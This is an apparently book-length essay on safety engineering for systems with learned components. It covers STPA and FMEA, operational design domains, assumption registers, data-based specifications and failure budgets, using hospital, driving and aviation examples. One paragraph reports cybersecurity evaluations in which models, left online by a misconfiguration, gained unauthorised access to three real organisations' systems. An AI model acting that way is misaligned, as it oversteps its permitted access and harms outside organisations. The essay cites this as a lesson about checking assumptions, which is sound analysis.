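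A programmer can't implement that yet, because the software has no way to observe an assessment, just as the zoo's turnstile couldn't observe visitors entering. In the fourth step, finding loss scenarios, the analyst works out what to change by asking why the software would stop too soon. The software may have broken down, its rules may be wrong, another controller may have given it an unsafe command, or its process model may be wrong.

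Suppose the software marks a patient as "attended" when the nurse presses "acknowledge". She presses it to silence the phone while changing another patient's drip, intending to go to the first patient next, but then has to help someone who has fallen. The alert stops and nobody goes to the first patient. The phone, network, software and model all worked correctly. The button press accurately showed that the nurse had read the message, but the designers treated it as evidence that she had attended to the patient.

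The analyst also looks for scenarios in which the controller gives the right command but nobody carries it out. For example, the software may keep sending the alert to the phone of a nurse whose shift has ended.

These scenarios lead to design constraints that a programmer can implement:

- The software counts a patient as assessed only when a nurse or doctor has entered new observations from the bedside.
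- "Acknowledge" silences the phone for at most five minutes.
- If no new observations arrive within ten minutes of the alert, the software also alerts the nurse in charge.

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists timing limits, confirmation steps and interface changes among the usual products of an STPA, and notes that analysts can word them so that testers can check them. The times here can already be checked against H-1. The model may take up to 15 minutes to process a new measurement, and the second alert follows ten minutes later, leaving the nurse in charge five minutes to reach the patient. If that is too short, the model has to run more often or the second alert has to come sooner.

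The second alert also adds to the workload of the nurse in charge, which could cause H-3. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis with the changed control structure, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) prescribes.

### Comparison with failure mode and effects analysis

Engineers have used failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, and the National Academies committee lists it among the basic tools of safety-critical design. As *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes it, the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The risk priority number is usually the product of these three ratings, each scored from 1 to 10. In the hospital, a flat phone battery might score 8 for severity, 5 for likelihood and 4 for difficulty of detection, which gives 160. A crash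 of the alert server might score 9, 2 and 2, which gives 36, so the team would deal with the batteries first.

According to slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, FMEA can find failures even when they are harmless, such as a worn-out printer, while STPA can also find harm that occurs without a failure. Both can find the flat battery. The "acknowledge" button has no failure for an FMEA to list. An analyst who treated the nurse's tasks as components might still write "acknowledges the alert but does not go". Nothing in the FMEA procedure prompts that entry, whereas STPA requires the analyst to check whether a command could stop too soon.

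STPA also has gaps. It considers the worst case without estimating likelihoods, so it can't show that the batteries matter more than the server. Leveson and Thomas also say that a control structure doesn't normally capture physical closeness or the spread of fire, so an analyst could overlook a backup server in the same basement as the main one. Neither method can establish how often the model will miss a deteriorating patient, because that requires data.

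Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. But they are promoting their own method, and they cite presentations at MIT's workshops on it as evidence. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service. Google judged that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if done at the outset. This is encouraging, but Google made that judgement in hindsight, and no second team tried FMEA on the same service.

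*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to track can grow exponentially. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way to write loss scenarios, partly because newcomers can get stuck at that step. A small team can limit the work by starting with the control loops that could lead to its worst losses and using FMEA for the hardware.

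### The operational design domain and the scenario catalogue

The National Academies committee gives the example of a driving system that works only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. That is a reasonable start, but two engineers could disagree about whether drizzle counts as good weather. A usable ODD divides the conditions into attributes and gives each one limits that somebody can check. For vehicles, engineers commonly use three headings: scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, meaning everything that moves or could move. A made-up ODD for an automated car in town might include these rows:

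| Heading | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Road | Straight street, one lane each way, with parking lanes | Roundabouts, roadworks |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight, or night with working street lamps | Unlit streets at night |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 100 m | Under 100 m |
| Environmental conditions | Road surface | Dry or wet | Snow, ice |
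| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Pedestrians, cyclists, cars, lorries | Trams |
| Dynamic elements | The car's own speed | Up to 50 km/h | Over 50 km/h |

The team can then set performance targets for each condition and decide how the car will detect that it has left the ODD. The alert system's ODD would list wards, age groups, laboratory equipment and how often nurses take measurements. But an ODD can't list everything the system will meet. The committee warns that new kinds of vehicle, object or disease will appear even within the ODD.

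A scenario catalogue describes what can happen within the ODD. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) derive use cases, such as "passing parked vehicles", from stakeholders' needs, including laws and public expectations. Each use case covers a set of scenarios, and the ODD determines what can appear in them. Engineers first describe a scenario in a sentence, such as "a pedestrian steps out from between two parked cars", then add ranges, such as a walking speed of 1 to 2 m/s, and finally set exact values for a test. Nolte and colleagues point out that hazard analysis can begin with the sentence, before anyone has chosen a number.

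The catalogue can become too long. Four road layouts, three levels of light, four kinds of weather, five kinds of road user and six movements give 1,440 combinations, even without speed. The team has to choose, and the hazards are a good guide to which combinations matter.

### Describing the problem before the solution

Nolte and colleagues, from a German technical university and companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, separate the problem space from the solution space. A problem description states what the system must be able to do, and where, without mentioning any technology. Sensors, software and models belong to the solution space.

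One hypothetical example is a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. The car must obey traffic law and cause less risk than human drivers do in comparable conditions. Continuing along the lane becomes dangerous if the car is going too fast to stop when the pedestrian appears. The analysis attributes this hazard to a gap in the specification, which didn't state that the operational design domain (ODD) contains hidden areas with people in them. The remedy is to add such areas to the car's description of the world and to require that the car can respond to hidden pedestrians. Machine-learning requirements, such as training data with the hidden areas labelled, come only after that.

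The pedestrian brake example shows why it helps to describe the hazard before specifying the detector. With a 0.3-second delay and braking of 8 m/s², a car can stop within 10 m only from about 38 km/h or less. If the pedestrian might appear 5 m ahead, the limit is about 25 km/h. So one way to meet the requirement is to slow down beside parked cars. A team that started with "the camera must detect pedestrians within 0.1 seconds" might have worked on the detector for a year without considering lower speeds.

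Nolte and colleagues conclude that much of what engineers treat as an AI problem comes from the open world and would affect hand-written software just as much. The hidden pedestrian example supports this conclusion, since no kind of software can respond properly to something its designers left out of both the rules and the data. However, their work is a position paper, and they say nobody has yet fully connected descriptions of behaviour with the specific needs of AI.

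### The assumption register

Every ODD and every hazard analysis relies on domain assumptions, the D in D, S ⊨ R. Some are true at first but later become false. Leveson and Thomas describe a chemical company that decided in the 1970s that a certain catalyst was inert. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to it. The engineers who designed the next plant still assumed the catalyst was inert, and that plant had a serious accident too.

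Leveson and Thomas want a record for each assumption of how and when someone will check it and what to do if it is false. They also want someone to be responsible for the check and for acting on the result. Their main example is TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision and gives them a manoeuvre to avoid it. Its designers required it to handle aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots, because they assumed that airliners fly at no more than 600. The record shows which calculations depend on that figure and would be invalid if an airliner flew faster.

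In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, and the air traffic controller gave conflicting instructions. The TCAS designers had assumed that pilots would follow TCAS in such cases and that airlines would train them to do so, but one of the airlines had long been failing to give the training. The overall system also relied on two controllers being on duty, but the Swiss control centre had been running with only one at night for some time. Checking the rota and the training programme would have revealed both problems, but either nobody was responsible for checking the training or whoever was responsible didn't do it.

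Part of the hospital's register might look like this:

| Assumption | Owner | How the owner would notice | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every nurse on duty has a charged phone and is logged in | Ward manager | The software compares logins with the rota at each shift change | Send alerts to the nurse in charge |
| Measurements reach the record within five minutes | Head of nursing | Monthly comparison of the times on the monitors with those in the record | Repair the link or change the procedure |
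| Patients resemble those in the training data | Clinical data lead | Quarterly comparison of ages and diagnoses, and a check before any new ward joins | Test the model on local patients before using it there |

According to the National Academies committee, the problem in the last row is common in medical imaging. A model trained at a university hospital has a higher error rate at a hospital that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. The check is due before a new ward joins, and Leveson and Thomas call an event that triggers a check a signpost. Signposts keep the work manageable because many assumptions can fail only when something specific changes.

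Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests that the company ran assuming its models had no internet access. A misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, about three months before Anthropic's review found them.

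### Where to stop

Almost any cause has a further cause, so the team needs a rule for where to draw the system's boundary. Kroll and colleagues draw it very widely, counting procurement, culture, political and economic forces, and the incentives of people and institutions as parts of an AI system. The *STPA Handbook* draws it where the designers' control ends. Jackson and Zave's "machine" is narrower still and excludes even the nurse.

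No single system boundary is correct. An STPA guide from Eclipse, an open-source software organisation, calls the boundary an "arbitrary construct" that analysts define for their own purposes. But the team's choice affects what the analysis can find. In Tempe, a boundary around the car would have left out Uber's decision to cut the crew from two people to one. In the hospital, if managers judged nurses by how quickly they acknowledge alerts, the nurses would press the button sooner and would more often do so without going to the bedside. An analyst who had excluded incentives would miss the cause.

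The main argument for a narrow boundary is that it limits the amount of work. The hospital example covered one command from one controller. Ten controllers with five commands each, examined in four ways, would give 200 cells, many with several entries and each entry with several scenarios. If the analysis also has to cover the economics of health care, it may never be finished, and engineers can't do much about a national shortage of nurses.

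The two positions differ less than they seem to. Kroll and colleagues include only the parts of development, operation and management needed to assess how the system could lead to the losses already defined. A team can trace each cause outward until it reaches something that nobody in the analysis can change, then record that in the assumption register. For example, it could record the shortage of nurses as "each nurse has at most eight patients" and give the assumption an owner who watches the rota. The boundary therefore depends on who takes part, so the rota is inside it for a hospital but outside it for a company that sells alert software.

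This rule doesn't help when the cause is the team's own management. An engineer who writes "our director's deadline" in a list of causes may have to show that list to the director. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent part of the organisation may need to monitor assumptions and act on them, which would help here too.

### Models with no fixed context

All of this assumes that someone knows what the system is for. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't, because one customer will use it to mark essays and another to summarise medical notes. Lee, Zhu and colleagues write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) that traditional safety arguments depend on clear boundaries, stable designs and known ways of failing. A language model's behaviour varies with the wording of the prompt, and its supplier may update it without notice. The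 method of analysis may need adapting as well. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that the same step of an STPA can require different considerations for a simple linear model than for an opaque generative one.

However, the organisation that deploys the model usually knows the context. *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what the organisation can write down into four kinds of constraint. If the hospital uses a language model to draft discharge letters, technical constraints include how much of a patient's record the model can take in at once. Regulatory constraints determine which data it may read and how long the hospital may keep them. Institutional constraints cover roles and procedures, such as a rule that a doctor signs every letter. Normative constraints come from professional judgement about what makes a good letter.

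Xu and colleagues also ask whether each constraint is hard or soft, explicit or implicit, and fixed in advance or liable to change. A hard constraint must hold every time, so ordinary software should enforce it wherever possible. If the model has no connection to the email system, it can't send an unsigned letter, whatever the prompt contains. For a soft constraint, such as a preferred length, an instruction in the prompt is good enough. Implicit constraints take more work because experienced staff apply them without having written them down. Even written criteria needed revision in Xu and colleagues' project with an audit office, after auditors working with the model found inconsistencies in them. The approach has been used in three such projects, run by the people who designed it, which suggests that it is workable but not yet that it is better than the alternatives.

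The deployer can also restrict the input. A form that accepts only a patient number allows far fewer unexpected inputs than an open chat box. The assumption register can cover model updates. The assumption "the supplier has not changed the model" needs an owner, a fixed set of test letters to run every week, and a decision about who may switch the system off.

These measures work best when the task is narrow. A company that offers the public a general-purpose assistant can limit the assistant's tools and data, but it can't write an operational design domain (ODD) for what people will ask. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that STPA's loss scenarios would still give developers a better basis for assessing risk than an unstructured search for hazards.

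## Specifying behaviour that nobody can write down in full

The hospital team could write constraints for its alert software because those constraints deal with minutes, messages and entries in a record. "Silence the phone for at most five minutes" means the same to everyone who reads it. Nobody can write a constraint that precise for the model that judges whether a patient is deteriorating, or for the one that finds pedestrians in a picture. There are several reasons, and a remedy for one often does nothing for the others.

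### What counts as a pedestrian

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations, starts from the dictionary definition of a pedestrian as "a person going on foot", which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead includes them, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", which needs its own definition, and so on without end. Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It usually does little harm because human readers fill the gaps with common sense, but a programmer who has to relate the word "human" to pixels can't rely on that.

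The people who label training pictures still need a working definition of a pedestrian. Peng, Saeeda and colleagues (2025), in *A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)*, wrote one for an emergency braking system. A pedestrian is any live person on foot, including someone pushing a bicycle or scooter. A rider is anyone on a bicycle, scooter or skateboard, and a wheelchair user counts as a rider with an extra label. Annotators ignore reflections in shop windows. If a parked car hides someone's legs, they estimate where the feet are and draw the box around the whole body.

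These rules follow from what braking requires. Riders move faster than walkers, so the car has to brake earlier for them. The wheelchair label keeps the software from predicting a cyclist's speed for someone in a wheelchair. The software that predicts a person's path needs the position where their feet touch the ground. Under these rules, the woman in Tempe counts as a pedestrian, whereas Uber's software alternated between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

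A purpose can settle many questions that definitions can't, though not all of them. A man who has fallen in the road is neither on foot nor on a vehicle, so an annotator who followed the definitions literally would leave him out. Peng and colleagues tell annotators to flag doubtful pictures for a weekly call with the engineers. This catches such a case only if a picture of it turns up and an annotator has doubts about it.

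### Open surroundings and conflicting goals

Better definitions don't help with situations that nobody has thought of. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, describe a robot that parks customers' cars. A customer might ask whether it would notice a child left on the back seat or a pet asleep under the car, and what it would do if somebody ran after it shouting. Each answer could go into a specification, but the list would never be complete, because new objects keep appearing and known ones combine in new ways. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, call such surroundings an open context. They use the term "semantic gap" for the resulting difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification contains.

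Even a single, familiar goal can be hard to state. Harel and colleagues ask how an employer would specify a cleaning robot's work. The specification could list actions (where and how to sweep), objects (which kinds of dirt to remove) or results (how the floor should look afterwards). None of these covers the lamp the robot has to move, or the risk of breaking it.

Goals also conflict, as in another of their examples, where a factory delivery vehicle is carrying an urgent and expensive load when a safety problem arises that may justify stopping. Harel and colleagues doubt that the people involved could specify the right decision in advance. Courts can spend months deciding whether one person acted reasonably in one situation, even with the facts in front of them, and people writing a specification would have to settle thousands of such questions beforehand. This would be just as hard if programmers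 wrote all the software by hand.

### Examples in place of rules

Learning from data adds difficulties of its own, because the training examples take the place of a written specification. A wrong label is a mistake in that specification. If annotators have marked wheelchair users as vehicles, a model that does the same meets the specification. The examples also don't show which cases matter most. If 1% of the people in the training pictures use wheelchairs, a model could miss all of them and still find 99% of the people. An ordinary training procedure minimises the average error, so this model would score well.

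The examples may also fit several models that behave differently in use, a problem known as underspecification. Suppose that in nearly every training picture, pedestrians have an upright outline and visible legs. One model might rely on the outline and another on the legs, and both might find 98% of the people in test pictures from the same streets. But the model that relies on legs could miss a woman in a long coat, and the one that relies on the outline could miss a man bending over a pushchair. Nobody chose between these behaviours, and the random numbers from which training began may have determined which one the system learned.

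In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only in random choices made during training. Image classifiers with nearly the same score on the standard test differed much more on blurred or otherwise degraded pictures. Models for detecting diabetic eye disease did about equally well on pictures from familiar cameras, but their performance varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

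Distribution shift only partly explains these results, since some models did much better than others on the new pictures. An ordinary test could not have shown which ones would. Collecting more pictures of the original kind wouldn't have helped, because all the models already fitted those. The team has to add a requirement that distinguishes the models, such as a minimum score on people whose legs are hidden, but it must first suspect that legs matter.

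### Specifying the whole and leaving the component loose

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) suggest in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that it may be unnecessary to specify a learned component formally. They would instead precisely specify the behaviour of the whole system, or of a part large enough to have a clear purpose. For example, they would require a moving car to keep a minimum distance from any object. This requirement doesn't mention pedestrians, images or any learned component.

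For the learned component, they accept a "likely specification", which engineers can infer from recorded behaviour. Suppose that in a thousand simulated drives without a collision, the detector always reported a person by the time the car was 25 m away. "Reports every person by 25 m" is then a likely specification. Testers can check the detector against it, although the car might still have avoided a collision if the detector had reported later.

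Rueß and Burton suggest deriving the component's specification by working backwards from the controller. In slightly simplified notation, they require that

perception(x) ∈ wp(controller, Safe) for every x in Safe

where Safe is the set of situations that the engineers know to be safe, and wp, the "weakest precondition", is the set of all detector outputs that lead the controller to keep the car in such a situation. The pedestrian brake shows what this means. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 16.2 m to react and stop, and the controller brakes once the reported distance is 20 m or less. The detector may therefore overstate the distance by up to about 3.8 m. Understating it can't cause a collision with the pedestrian, though it makes the car brake too early. If the controller brakes for every obstacle, the label doesn't matter at all.

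The result is an exact requirement on the detector that contains no definition of a pedestrian. How often the detector may break it depends on the safety target for the whole system. Rueß and Burton call their proposals initial ideas that still need to be developed and tried on realistic systems. The calculation needs a controller whose rules the engineers know, so it doesn't work if a single network turns camera images into steering commands.

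The minimum-distance requirement has weaknesses too. Seshia and colleagues want the car to monitor it with its own sensors, but a car that fails to detect a man will not register a violation, however close it gets to him. The words "any object" also include a drifting plastic bag. If the engineers exempt bags, they have to define a bag, so they again face the problem of defining objects in words.

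### Data as part of the specification

Delseny and colleagues accept that data may sometimes be the only way to specify what a component should do. They conclude that the team must treat the dataset as part of the specification and ensure that, like written requirements, it is correct, complete, consistent and accurate. The dataset must also be representative of the real surroundings, or the specification is incomplete.

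The National Academies committee similarly wants engineers to specify a learned component by the amount of training data and by the "dimensions of variability" that the data must cover, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, add that every requirement the system passes down to the learned component must have a matching requirement on the data, the model, or both. A reviewer applying this rule would find a gap if the brake had to work for wheelchair users but no data or model requirement covered them.

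Peng and colleagues give examples of data requirements. For the emergency brake, at least 10% of the road users in the data must be wheelchair users, at least 15% scooter users and at least 5% children. In at least 5% of cases, more than half of the person must be hidden. Annotators must find more than 99% of the road users, and more than 95% of their labels distinguishing pedestrians from riders must be correct.

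On most streets, far fewer than 10% of people use wheelchairs, so this dataset is deliberately unrepresentative. This doesn't contradict Delseny and colleagues if the team distinguishes test data from training data. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, treat the test data as the requirement and the training data as part of the design. Test data should match the conditions in which the system will operate, but engineers may put whatever they like into the training data if it helps the model pass. Teams usually collect one set of pictures and split it at random, so any skew in the training data also ends up in the test data.

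Data is hard to review as a specification because nobody can read a million pictures the way a reviewer reads ten pages of requirements. Delseny and colleagues leave open how a team should find the unintended behaviour that training has added, and when it can stop revising. They also point out that nobody can show that a sample is representative when the true distribution is unknown, as it normally is on a public road. The evidence for Peng and colleagues' scheme is thin. They judged their own design to address at least one cause of each of the 18 kinds of annotation error in a published list, but no annotation team had yet worked with it.

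### A separate requirement for each condition

Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car-parts maker DENSO, show how a written requirement can be attached to test data. They first specify how the test data should divide among the conditions of use:

| Weather | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | 40% | 30% |
| Rainy | 20% | 10% |

They then set a required confusion matrix for each of the four conditions. A confusion matrix records how often a model gives each label to each kind of object. These are the requirements for fine weather:

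| Condition | Actual object | Labelled pedestrian | Labelled vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine day | Pedestrian | 90% | 10% |
| Fine day | Vehicle | 20% | 80% |
| Fine night | Pedestrian | 85% | 15% |
| Fine night | Vehicle | 15% | 85% |

Pedestrians have priority on fine days, because many people are out walking, and vehicles have priority on rainy nights. The percentages are only illustrations, and a real braking system that misclassified one pedestrian in ten as a vehicle would be alarming.

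A single average would not show that pedestrians have priority by day. If the test contains equal numbers of pedestrians and vehicles, both matrices above give an accuracy of 85%. A model that labelled only 80% of pedestrians correctly but 90% of vehicles would also score 85%, even though it would mislabel twice as many pedestrians as the daytime requirement allows.

Averaging over conditions can also hide failures. Suppose pedestrians are spread over the conditions in the same proportions as the test data. The two fine-weather requirements then average (0.4 × 90 + 0.3 × 85) / 0.7 = 87.9% for pedestrians. A model that labels 97% of them correctly by day and 76% at night averages 88.0%, so it passes on the average even though it mislabels 24% of pedestrians as vehicles at night, when the limit is 15%. Rainy nights make up only a tenth of the data, so a 40-point drop in the model's score there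 would lower the overall average by only 4 points.

The table of conditions also belongs in the assumption register, since it will no longer fit if the manufacturer starts selling the car in a rainier country.

But the matrices have no column for an object that the model fails to report, which is the most dangerous error in a brake, so a team using the method would have to add one. The number of conditions also grows as quickly as it does in a scenario catalogue. Kuwajima and colleagues mention a list of things that can go wrong in computer vision that already has 1,469 entries. Here too, the team can use the hazards to decide which conditions deserve their own requirement.

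### Properties that must always hold

A team can also write down the few things it is sure of and leave the rest open. Rueß and Burton describe this for whole systems as a safety envelope, a set of situations that the engineers know to be safe and that the system must not leave. One of their examples is the minimum following distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from the company Mobileye. For two cars travelling at the same speed, a simplified form is

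d = v·t + v²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

where v is the speed, t the following car's reaction time, b the braking that the following car can count on, and B the hardest braking of the car in front. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and with braking of 8 m/s² for both, d is 4.2 m. If wet leaves reduce the following car's braking to 5 m/s² and the car in front can still manage 8, d is 11.4 m. Anyone with the speeds and distances can check whether a car has kept to this rule. Its guarantee against a collision, however, is only as good as the assumed values of t, b and B.

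Engineers can state such properties for a learned component as well. For example, an object's label shouldn't change because the picture has shifted slightly, and a pedestrian can't move 10 m in a tenth of a second. The most studied property is resilience to small changes. Rueß and Burton call a network ε-resilient at a picture x if it gives the same or a similar answer for every picture x' that differs from x by less than ε.

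The strict requirement that a network's answer stay the same when a picture changes by less than ε makes sense only around chosen pictures, such as those in the test data. If it applied to every possible picture, the network would have to give the same answer for all of them, because a series of changes, each smaller than ε, can turn any picture into any other, even a pedestrian into an empty road.

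A more general weakness of partial specifications is that useless systems can meet them. A detector that never reports anybody is perfectly resilient, and a car that stays in the garage never follows too closely. The team still needs other requirements to make the system do its job.

Choosing ε is also hard, because pixel difference is a poor measure of what matters. Dimming the whole picture changes every pixel but doesn't affect a person's judgement. A distant child may occupy only a few dozen pixels, so a very small change can remove her.

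### Human perception as the yardstick

In 2020, Hu, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues proposed letting people determine how large a change a system must tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) developed this idea into a full method. Its rule is that if a change to a picture doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the system's decision either.

The researchers degrade pictures step by step, for instance by blurring them or changing the brightness, and ask people what they see. The model must maintain its performance up to the point where people start to make more mistakes. The 2022 work covered eight kinds of change with about 2,000 participants.

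Suppose people recognise pedestrians as well as in clear air until fog exceeds strength 6 on a scale of 10, while a detector gets worse from strength 4. Tests would then show that the detector violates the requirement between strengths 4 and 6, without anyone having to define "pedestrian". One version of the requirement can also be tested without labelling the pictures, because the model only has to give the same answer for the foggy picture as for the clear one.

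The method concerns how performance changes, so a model that misses a man in both clear air and fog still satisfies the rule. The team must therefore set a separate requirement for clear pictures. The method also copies human limits. People see badly in the dark, and a car with radar should do better than they do. The participants look at still pictures with artificial damage, which is unlike driving through real fog. Finally, the method needs a task that people do well by looking. For the hospital's model, which combines dozens of measurements, there may be no human judgement reliable enough to serve as the standard.

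### What practitioners report

All these methods come from researchers or from companies' research departments, and studies of ordinary projects suggest that the more common trouble is simpler. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers who work on perception for vehicles, mostly in Sweden. The interviews took place between March and June 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Two researchers coded the transcripts independently and grouped the results into themes. (They write of 13 companies, although their list of interviewees names 11.)

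Requirements debt is their term for requirements that a team has allowed to become incomplete, ambiguous or out of date, and that will cost more to repair later. They say it arises mainly because engineers change a system's behaviour, by retraining a model or replacing a sensor, faster than the team updates the requirements. For example, when the resolution of a laser scanner changes, the software that combines its data with the cameras' data needs recalibrating and several requirements need new values. Outside rules change too. One engineering manager said that the European crash-test programme used to be the only target, and that individual countries now adjust the tests.

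One interviewee, a solution architect, judges a new model by its worst accuracy across all scenarios, which is close to what Kuwajima and colleagues' separate matrices require. Another, a machine-learning engineer, accepts that a new version may do worse in some respect if this "is justified by an improvement somewhere else". That may be sensible, but it is a decision about conflicting goals, and unless someone records it, the specification changes without anyone noticing.

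Saeeda and Abraham give stronger evidence for the changes than for the debt. Most of the remarks they quote are about new technology and rising expectations, and the researchers often make the link to outdated documents themselves. As evidence of one kind of debt, they quote a chief executive's prediction that computing will move to quantum machines. They didn't measure how many requirements were out of date or whether this caused any failures.

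An earlier project by Villamizar, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) looked at what teams leave out at the start. *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* lists 45 points that a specification should consider, which the researchers discussed with a focus group of three data scientists, two developers and three project leads. They later extended the list to 59 points, covering the system's objectives, the users' experience, the infrastructure, the model and the data. They tried it in two university courses, with practitioners, and in two projects at a large Brazilian online retailer, and report that it helped teams notice important parts of the system that they would otherwise have missed. The evidence comes from their own trials, but it agrees with their observation that teams outside the largest technology companies concentrate on the model's accuracy and seldom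 specify how data arrive or what happens after a mistake.

A team can lack a requirement because nobody wrote it, or be misled by one that is no longer correct. A better definition of "pedestrian" would not fix either problem.

### Revising requirements after failures

If a specification is never complete and soon goes out of date, completeness may be the wrong aim. Harel and colleagues believe that no explicit specification can cover "the diversity and chaos of the real world", and they expect developers to learn much of what they want by watching the system. For example, someone might notice that an automated golf cart follows the same path so precisely that it wears out the grass. Nobody would have thought of that beforehand, but afterwards developers can easily require the cart to vary its route. Bennaceur and colleagues similarly used simulated failures to decide whether to change the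 specification, the requirement or the domain assumptions.

Learning requirements from failures works best when the failures do little harm and are easy to see, as with worn grass. A missed case of sepsis may never be recognised as a software failure, and a collision does too much harm to be an acceptable way of discovering a requirement. It is therefore better to provoke failures in simulation or on a closed course first.

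When developers keep revising a specification, an assessor, such as a regulator or a buyer's safety engineer, has no fixed standard to judge the system against. According to Rueß and Burton, present certification schemes call for a correct and complete specification before operation begins. If developers may revise the specification after each failure, they can describe any failure as a gap in the specification rather than a breach of it. Test results also lose value, because they refer to a version of the requirements that may no longer apply. Saeeda and Abraham say that requirements debt damages auditability, among other things.

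Peng and colleagues give each version of the annotation rules a number and an owner and attach that number to every batch of labelled data, so an assessor can find out which definition of "rider" a model learned. Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of the checks the team has postponed. A team can also freeze the requirements before each round of tests and record the reason for every later change. Assessors should look most closely at changes that make a requirement easier to meet. If a model labels 76% of pedestrians correctly at night and the next version of the specification requires 75% instead of 85%, the developers may have learned something about the task, or they may have lowered the requirement to match the model's existing performance.

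Rueß and Burton also describe an alternative basis for approval, the Overarching Properties. The developer has to show that the team has correctly captured what the system is supposed to do, that the system does this in foreseeable conditions, and that it causes no unacceptable harm. An assessor could apply these properties while the specification is still changing, because the third doesn't depend on what the specification contains. A braking system that meets every written requirement but still lets the vehicle hit the man lying in the road would fail the third property. When Rueß and Burton wrote, certifiers had not widely adopted the Overarching Properties.

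## Turning a safety target for the system into a target for the learned component

The percentages in Kuwajima and colleagues' requirements are invented examples. In a real product, such a figure should be derived from the failure rate allowed for the whole system. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through this derivation for a device that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a No Entry sign. Pai adapted the device from one analysed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024).

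### Twelve images for each sign

A camera on the aircraft sends a stream of images to a neural network, which classifies each one by whether it shows a No Entry sign. Ordinary code collects twelve of these results and confirms a sign if at least six are detections, in any order. The crew then get an alert. The network and the counting code are both part of the learned component.

The figure of twelve images comes from the time available. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.43 m/s) and can slow by 6 m/s every second, and a pilot takes 3 seconds to react to the alert. The aircraft covers 46.3 m in those 3 seconds and then needs 15.43² / (2 × 6) = 19.8 m to stop, or about 66 m in all. The network has to recognise a sign from at most 85 m away, which leaves 19 m, and the aircraft covers that in 1.2 seconds. Pai takes the number of images from Dmitriev and colleagues without repeating their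 derivation, but twelve images in 1.2 seconds would mean about ten per second.

The aircraft covers most of the distance while the pilot reacts. If the pilot reacted in 2 seconds, there would be time for about 22 images. If a slippery surface halved the braking, the aircraft would need 86 m, and even a perfect network would confirm the sign too late. The assumed reaction time and braking therefore both belong in the assumption register.

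### The failure budget

In civil aviation, how often a function may fail depends on how bad the consequences are. The pilots still look for signs themselves, so Dmitriev and colleagues rated a failure of the alert as minor, which allows one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

Engineers divide this allowance among the parts with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from the unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. Here the alert can malfunction because of the flight warning system, because of other hardware, or because the learned component fails to confirm the sign. Any one of these is enough, so their probabilities roughly add up. The learned component is allowed 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, a tenth of the total for a four-hour flight. Pai halves this because an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, which leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 5,000. Pai gives the figure per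 taxi operation, but after the halving it is easiest to read as a limit for each sign.

Including a learned component in a fault tree departs from aviation practice, in which engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware. For software, they prescribe how rigorous the development must be, because a program with a bug fails every time it gets the same input. A trained network also gives the same answer every time it gets the same image. But Pai argues that the images vary, so over many of them the network is wrong in a stable proportion of cases, which engineers can treat as a probability.

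The budget depends on the role of the component as much as on its design. *Runway Sign Classifier* considers a similar network in several roles. As an aid to pilots, its failures have minor effects, but if it helps to steer an aircraft without a pilot, it needs one of the two strictest levels of development. (*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) describes the network itself as the same kind of sign detector in each case.)

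### From the budget to a miss rate

The learned component fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more of the twelve images. If each image has the same miss rate p, and the misses are independent of each other, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

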